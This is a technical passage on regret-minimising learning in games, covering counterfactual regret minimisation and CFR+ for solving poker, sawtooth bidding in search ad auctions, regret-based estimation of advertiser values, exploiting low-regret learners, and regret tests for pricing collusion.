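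Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) avoids this by placing a separate regret-matching learner at each decision point. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced it in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007). A decision point $I$, or information set, contains all the situations a player cannot tell apart, such as those with the same hand and bets but different hidden cards.

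Let $u^t(I,a)$ be what the player would earn on average in round $t$ by taking action $a$ at $I$ and following the current strategies afterwards, and let $u^t(I)$ be what the current strategy earns there. The counterfactual regret for $a$ is

$$R^T(I,a)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T w^t(I)\left[u^t(I,a)-u^t(I)\right].$$

The weight $w^t(I)$ is the probability that the cards and the opponent's play lead to $I$, assuming that the player takes every action needed to get there. The learner at $I$ then applies regret matching to these regrets.

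Kuhn poker is small enough to work through by hand. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each player pays 1 into the pot and gets one card, and the only possible bet is 1. Suppose Row holds the queen and passes, and Column bets. If Row folds, he loses 1. If he calls, he wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king.

Suppose also that Column always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack with probability $b$. Row has the queen and Column the king in one deal in six, and Row has the queen and Column the jack in another one in six, so the weight is $(1+b)/6$. The last column of the table shows the total regrets, before division by $T$.

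| Round | Column bluffs | Weight | Calling earns | Folding earns | Row calls | Total regrets afterwards: call, fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ½ | ¼ | −⅔ | −1 | ½ | 1/24, −1/24 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/6 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1/24, 1/8 |
| 3 | ⅓ | 2/9 | −1 | −1 | ¼ | 1/24, 1/8 |

In round 1 calling beats folding by ⅓, so Row's even mixture falls short of calling by 1/6. Multiplying by the weight of ¼ gives the regret of 1/24. Row therefore always calls in round 2, when Column has stopped bluffing, and regrets not folding. In round 3 Column bluffs at the equilibrium rate, which makes Row indifferent, so Row's regrets don't change and nothing pushes his calling rate towards equilibrium. The same indifference makes play rotate in matching pennies.

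The table leaves out Row's own probability of passing with the queen, so the learner at this decision point would have kept learning even if he had bet with every queen.

The separate regrets also limit the player's overall regret. Compare his play with any fixed alternative strategy. The alternative's average gain is a sum over decision points. Each term is the counterfactual regret for what the alternative does there, multiplied by the probability that its own earlier choices lead there. That probability is at most one, so the gain cannot exceed the sum of the largest positive regrets at all the decision points. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that

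$$\text{overall regret}\;\le\;\sum_I\max_a\left[R^T(I,a)\right]^+\;\le\;h\,N\sqrt{\frac mT},$$

where $N$ is the number of the player's decision points, $m$ the largest number of actions at any of them, and $h$ the payoff range.

The bound is useless for predicting practical results. Zinkevich and colleagues solved a simplified poker game with 57 million decision points in 2 billion rounds. If each player has half of those points and three actions at each, the bound is about a thousand times the payoff range. They mention a tighter bound for poker, and their program did far better than the general bound guarantees.

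### Why solvers store an average

In zero-sum games, vanishing regret brings the average strategies to equilibrium, and CFR guarantees this kind of convergence. To compute the average at a decision point, CFR weights each round's strategy by the probability that the player's own choices led there, rather than weighting all rounds equally.

For example, suppose that in one round Row passes with every queen and folds if Column bets. In the next round he bets with every queen, though his strategy is to call if he passes and Column bets. The correct average always folds after a pass and a bet, because Row could face that decision only in the first round. A plain mean of the two strategies would call half the time, even though Row never called.

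The average strategy needs a second table as large as the table of regrets, and the program must update it in every round. This hardly matters in small games, but for the full game of heads-up limit hold'em (two players, fixed bet sizes), the two tables would take 262 terabytes at four bytes per number. Bowling and colleagues compressed the regrets to 11 terabytes and estimated that the average strategy would take another 6.

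Good current strategies also matter because some programs recompute their strategy for the situation at hand during play. Li and Huang point out that the strategy these programs actually use needs to converge.

### Solving heads-up limit hold'em

The full game has about $10^{18}$ states, so early programs solved simplified versions that grouped similar hands together. Zinkevich and colleagues sorted hands into ten groups in each betting round, which cut the number of states to $1.65\times10^{12}$, a hundred times more than earlier methods could handle. They also sampled random deals, so each learning iteration visited only 18,496 states. After less than 14 days on four processors, the strategy was exploitable by 2.2 thousandths of a big blind per hand in the simplified game. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. Exploitability is how far a strategy's earnings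 against a perfect opponent fall below the value of the game, averaged over the two seats. It equals half the duality gap. A player who always folds loses 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

Such a strategy can do much worse in the real game. *Hyperborean 2007*, a program from the same university, also used CFR. In full hold'em it could lose 298 thousandths of a big blind per hand to a perfect opponent, according to *Heads up limit poker is solved* (2017), an extended version of Bowling and colleagues' paper.

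Bowling and colleagues solved the full game without grouping hands. Their variant, CFR+, uses the clipped rule RM+ at each decision point and updates the players in turn. It goes through the entire game in every round instead of sampling. The computation ran for 1,579 rounds over 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores.

The resulting strategy, called Cepheus, was exploitable by 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game. To decide whether that was close enough to zero, Bowling and colleagues imagined a perfect opponent who plays 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. The result of one game has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over these 61 million games has a standard deviation of about 0.64 thousandths of a big blind. An opponent who wins an average of 1 thousandth per game in the long run would still fail to come out ahead about one time in twenty, so a lifetime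 of play could not reliably show that Cepheus is beatable. The solution also shows that the dealer has an advantage of between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per game.

An unexploitable strategy is not designed to take advantage of an opponent's mistakes. Cepheus, which no longer updates its strategy, won only 27 thousandths of a big blind per game from *Hyperborean 2007*, less than a tenth of what a perfect opponent would have won.

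### When the current strategy beat the average

Cepheus plays the current strategy from the final iteration of CFR+. Its programmers also computed the average strategy, found that it was more exploitable, and discarded it. The guarantee for CFR+ covers only the average strategy, but the programmers didn't need a guarantee because they could measure the final strategy's exploitability directly.

*Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) compares CFR and CFR+ in Rhode Island hold'em, a smaller test game. The current strategy did not converge under CFR, but under CFR+ it appeared to converge, and faster than CFR's average strategy. Averages adapt slowly because they retain poor early strategies. CFR+ weights round $t$ in proportion to $t$, but the first 400 of 1,579 rounds still receive about 6% of the weight. Tammelin and colleagues found that this weighting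 helps CFR+ but makes CFR worse.

Good results in poker do not carry over to all zero-sum games, since RM+'s current strategies kept changing in the three-by-three game that Cai and colleagues tested.

Nguyen and colleagues have since tested six newer solvers, all with alternating updates, on 15 games that included Kuhn poker and three sizes of Leduc. In most games the current strategy was far less exploitable than the plain average. An average with more than 90% of its weight on the last tenth of the rounds was usually slightly less exploitable than the current strategy.

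They also compared their half-prediction rule with PRM+. The table shows the number of rounds PRM+ needed divided by the number half-prediction needed, so a value above 1 means half-prediction needed fewer rounds.

| Game | Exploitability $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-9}$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kuhn | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Leduc | 1.69 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Leduc, 9 ranks | 1.00 | 0.52 | neither reached it |
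| Leduc, 13 ranks | 1.07 | 1.63 | neither reached it |

Half-prediction did better in 20 of the 33 comparisons across all the games and worse in 6, but in poker neither solver is consistently better. On pieces of no-limit hold'em, a solver that discounts old regrets was the fastest. The convergence proof for half-prediction does not cover the poker runs, which have a learner at every decision point.

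Measuring exploitability takes a lot of computation, because the program must work out a perfect opponent's reply throughout the game. Li and Huang found an indicator that takes less, the size of the regret updates. On Kuhn and Leduc poker it followed the duality gap closely, with correlations of 0.998 and 0.997 on logarithmic scales. No theorem yet explains this for sequential games.

### Bids that climb and collapse

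Search engines auction the advertising spaces beside their results, and the same advertisers may compete for the same search term all day. In the early auctions of Overture, later part of Yahoo, advertisers paid their own bid for each click and could change it at any time. Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, found sawtooth patterns in bids from June 2002 to June 2003. Rivals outbid one another in small steps until one dropped to a low bid, the other followed, and the climb began again. They estimate that Overture might have earned more if it had prevented this behaviour, and they reported in an earlier draft that it had not disappeared over time.

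Simple best replies are enough to produce this pattern. Suppose the top place brings 100 clicks an hour and the second place 50. Two advertisers each value a click at $1, the lowest allowed bid is 10 cents, and they take turns changing their bids, one change an hour. The second place at 10 cents earns $45 an hour. Outbidding the rival by a cent earns more if the new bid is at most 54 cents. So the bids climb to 54 cents, the next advertiser drops to 10, the other answers with 11, and the cycle repeats.

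These advertisers do not track regret, but they would pass a test for low external regret. Each averages $50.76 an hour. The best fixed bid against the rival's sequence, 32 cents, would have earned $51.00, so external regret is only about 0.5% of earnings.

Conditional regret is much larger. An advertiser who bids 30 cents faces a rival who bids 29 cents for one hour and 31 cents the next. A bid of 32 cents would have won the top place in both hours. Replacing every bid with its best substitute in this way would raise the advertiser's earnings by about $15 an hour, or 30%.

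The sawtooth pattern suggests that each bidder was playing a best reply to its rival's latest bid. After many cycles, the rival's accumulated record hardly changes from hour to hour, so a bidder who responded to that record would have little reason to climb one cent at a time and then drop by 44 cents. This argument relies on a simple model, though, and real advertisers may have used software with quite different rules.

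### Inferring values from low regret

Economists often want to know what a click is worth to an advertiser, for instance to predict revenue under other auction rules. The usual method assumes a Nash equilibrium and infers the value that would make each bid a best reply. That assumption is doubtful when bids keep changing.

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, in *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015), assume only that advertisers learn well enough to have low regret. They apply this assumption to data from Microsoft's search auctions, in which the price of a click depends on the next lower bid.

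Suppose an advertiser got 100 clicks a day for $60. Replaying the auctions with other bids shows that a higher bid would have brought 120 clicks for $90, and a lower one 70 clicks for $36. Let $v$ be the value of a click and $\varepsilon$ the advertiser's average daily regret. Neither alternative may beat the actual bids by more than $\varepsilon$, so

$$20v-30\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad 24-30v\le\varepsilon.$$

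If the advertiser has no regret, a click is worth between $0.80 and $1.50 to it. If its regret is up to $3 a day, the range widens to between $0.70 and $1.65. Each further alternative bid adds a similar condition, and the pairs of value and regret that meet all the conditions are the possible ones. If no value fits with zero regret, the smallest regret among these pairs is the least that could explain the bids.

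The method calculates which values would be consistent with a given amount of regret, so it does not establish that an advertiser has low regret. To get a single value, a researcher must add an assumption, for example by choosing the value-regret pair with the least regret.

Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested such estimates in a laboratory advertising auction, where they could compare the estimates with the players' actual valuations. Estimates based on regret were at least as accurate as those based on equilibrium. Players with high values minimised regret, but players with low values bid far too much, so an analyst who assumed low regret would overestimate what clicks were worth to the low-value players. Nisan and Noti suggest correcting for this bias.

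Other researchers have used the idea outside search auctions. Lomys and Magnolfi, in *Estimation of Games under No Regret*, work with the long-run record of play, which must approach a version of coarse correlated equilibrium for players with private information. In another version of the work, they apply a related method to prices in an online marketplace and bound the sellers' costs. The results are ranges, partly because the equilibrium set is large. *Advancing ad auction realism* instead assumes one particular learning model and searches for the values that make its simulated bids match data from a large e-commerce site. This gives more precise answers, but they depend on advertisers learning as the model does.

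### Exploiting a learner with low external regret

A learner's opponent may know the learning rule and plan many rounds ahead. Hartline compares what such an opponent can earn with the Stackelberg payoff, the most a leader can get by committing to one mixed strategy and letting the other player best-reply. The opponent can always get that much, because any reasonable learner eventually best-replies to a fixed strategy. Hartline credits Braverman, Deng and their co-authors with showing that an opponent can get more from some learners with low external regret, but not from learners with low swap regret.

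The following game shows how, with the leader's payoff first. Deng and co-authors use one much like it.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Up** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader wants the outcome (Down, Right), but the learner prefers Middle if Down is more likely than Up. The leader can therefore play Down at most half the time without making the learner switch to Middle, and a fixed strategy earns the leader at most 0.

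Suppose the leader plays Up for 1,000 rounds and then Down for 1,000. A learner who uses fictitious play soon settles on Left, whose total payoff reaches 100 while Middle's falls to −1,000. After the switch, Left's total drops to zero in 100 rounds. The learner then plays Right for about 900 rounds, because Middle's total is still climbing from −1,000. The leader earns 2 in each of these rounds, which averages 0.9 per round over the whole game.

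The learner earns about 0 in total. Left would have earned −900, and Middle and Right 0 each, so the learner has almost no external regret. Regret matching follows nearly the same path, because the regret for Middle is also far below zero at the switch.

The loss shows up in the conditional regret from Right to Middle, which is 0.45 because Middle would have earned 1 in each of the 900 rounds when the learner played Right.

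The general argument groups the rounds by the learner's action. If the learner has no swap regret, each action he used was a best reply to the leader's average play in the rounds when he used it. The leader's average payoff in each group is therefore at most what the leader could get by committing to that average play, and so at most the Stackelberg payoff. The same bound then holds for the leader's average payoff over all rounds.

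### Regret tests for collusion

Two shops' pricing programs might learn to keep prices high without any agreement between the owners. Proving collusion usually requires evidence of an agreement, and programs may leave none. Hartline and co-authors propose judging the software by its regret instead.

Suppose 100 customers a day buy from the cheaper of two sellers, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Prices move in ten-cent steps, and the goods cost nothing to supply. If both sellers charge $2, each earns $100 a day. Either could earn $190 by charging $1.90, so a seller who stays at $2 has a regret of at least $90 a day. Competing sellers would undercut each other, but colluding sellers hold back because they expect retaliation. Regret is calculated with the rival's prices held fixed, so it leaves out that retaliation, and regret that stays high is a warning sign of collusion.

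Low external regret would be a weak defence, because a rival could exploit a seller's algorithm and steer both sellers towards high prices while the algorithm's external regret stayed near zero. Low swap regret is a stronger defence, because a rival cannot get more than the Stackelberg payoff by manipulating an algorithm that has it.

The test also depends on the seller's costs. If each item costs $1.80 to supply, a seller earns $10 a day at either $2 or $1.90, so the same prices involve no regret. An auditor who doesn't know the costs has the same problem as the economists who don't know what a click is worth, and a seller has an incentive to report high costs.

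### What bids and prices leave unseen

Several learning rules can fit the same record of bids, as with choices in the laboratory. Advertisers may also change their software, their budgets or the value they place on a click partway through, so a change in bids is not necessarily due to learning.

Payoffs from the bids advertisers did not make are also missing. The search engine can often reconstruct them, because it holds everyone's bids and can rerun each auction with one bid changed. Outside researchers usually have to estimate them. Even an exact rerun assumes that rivals would have bid the same. In the sawtooth example, a bid two cents higher would have kept the top place for both hours in the rerun, but a real rival would have outbid it within the hour.
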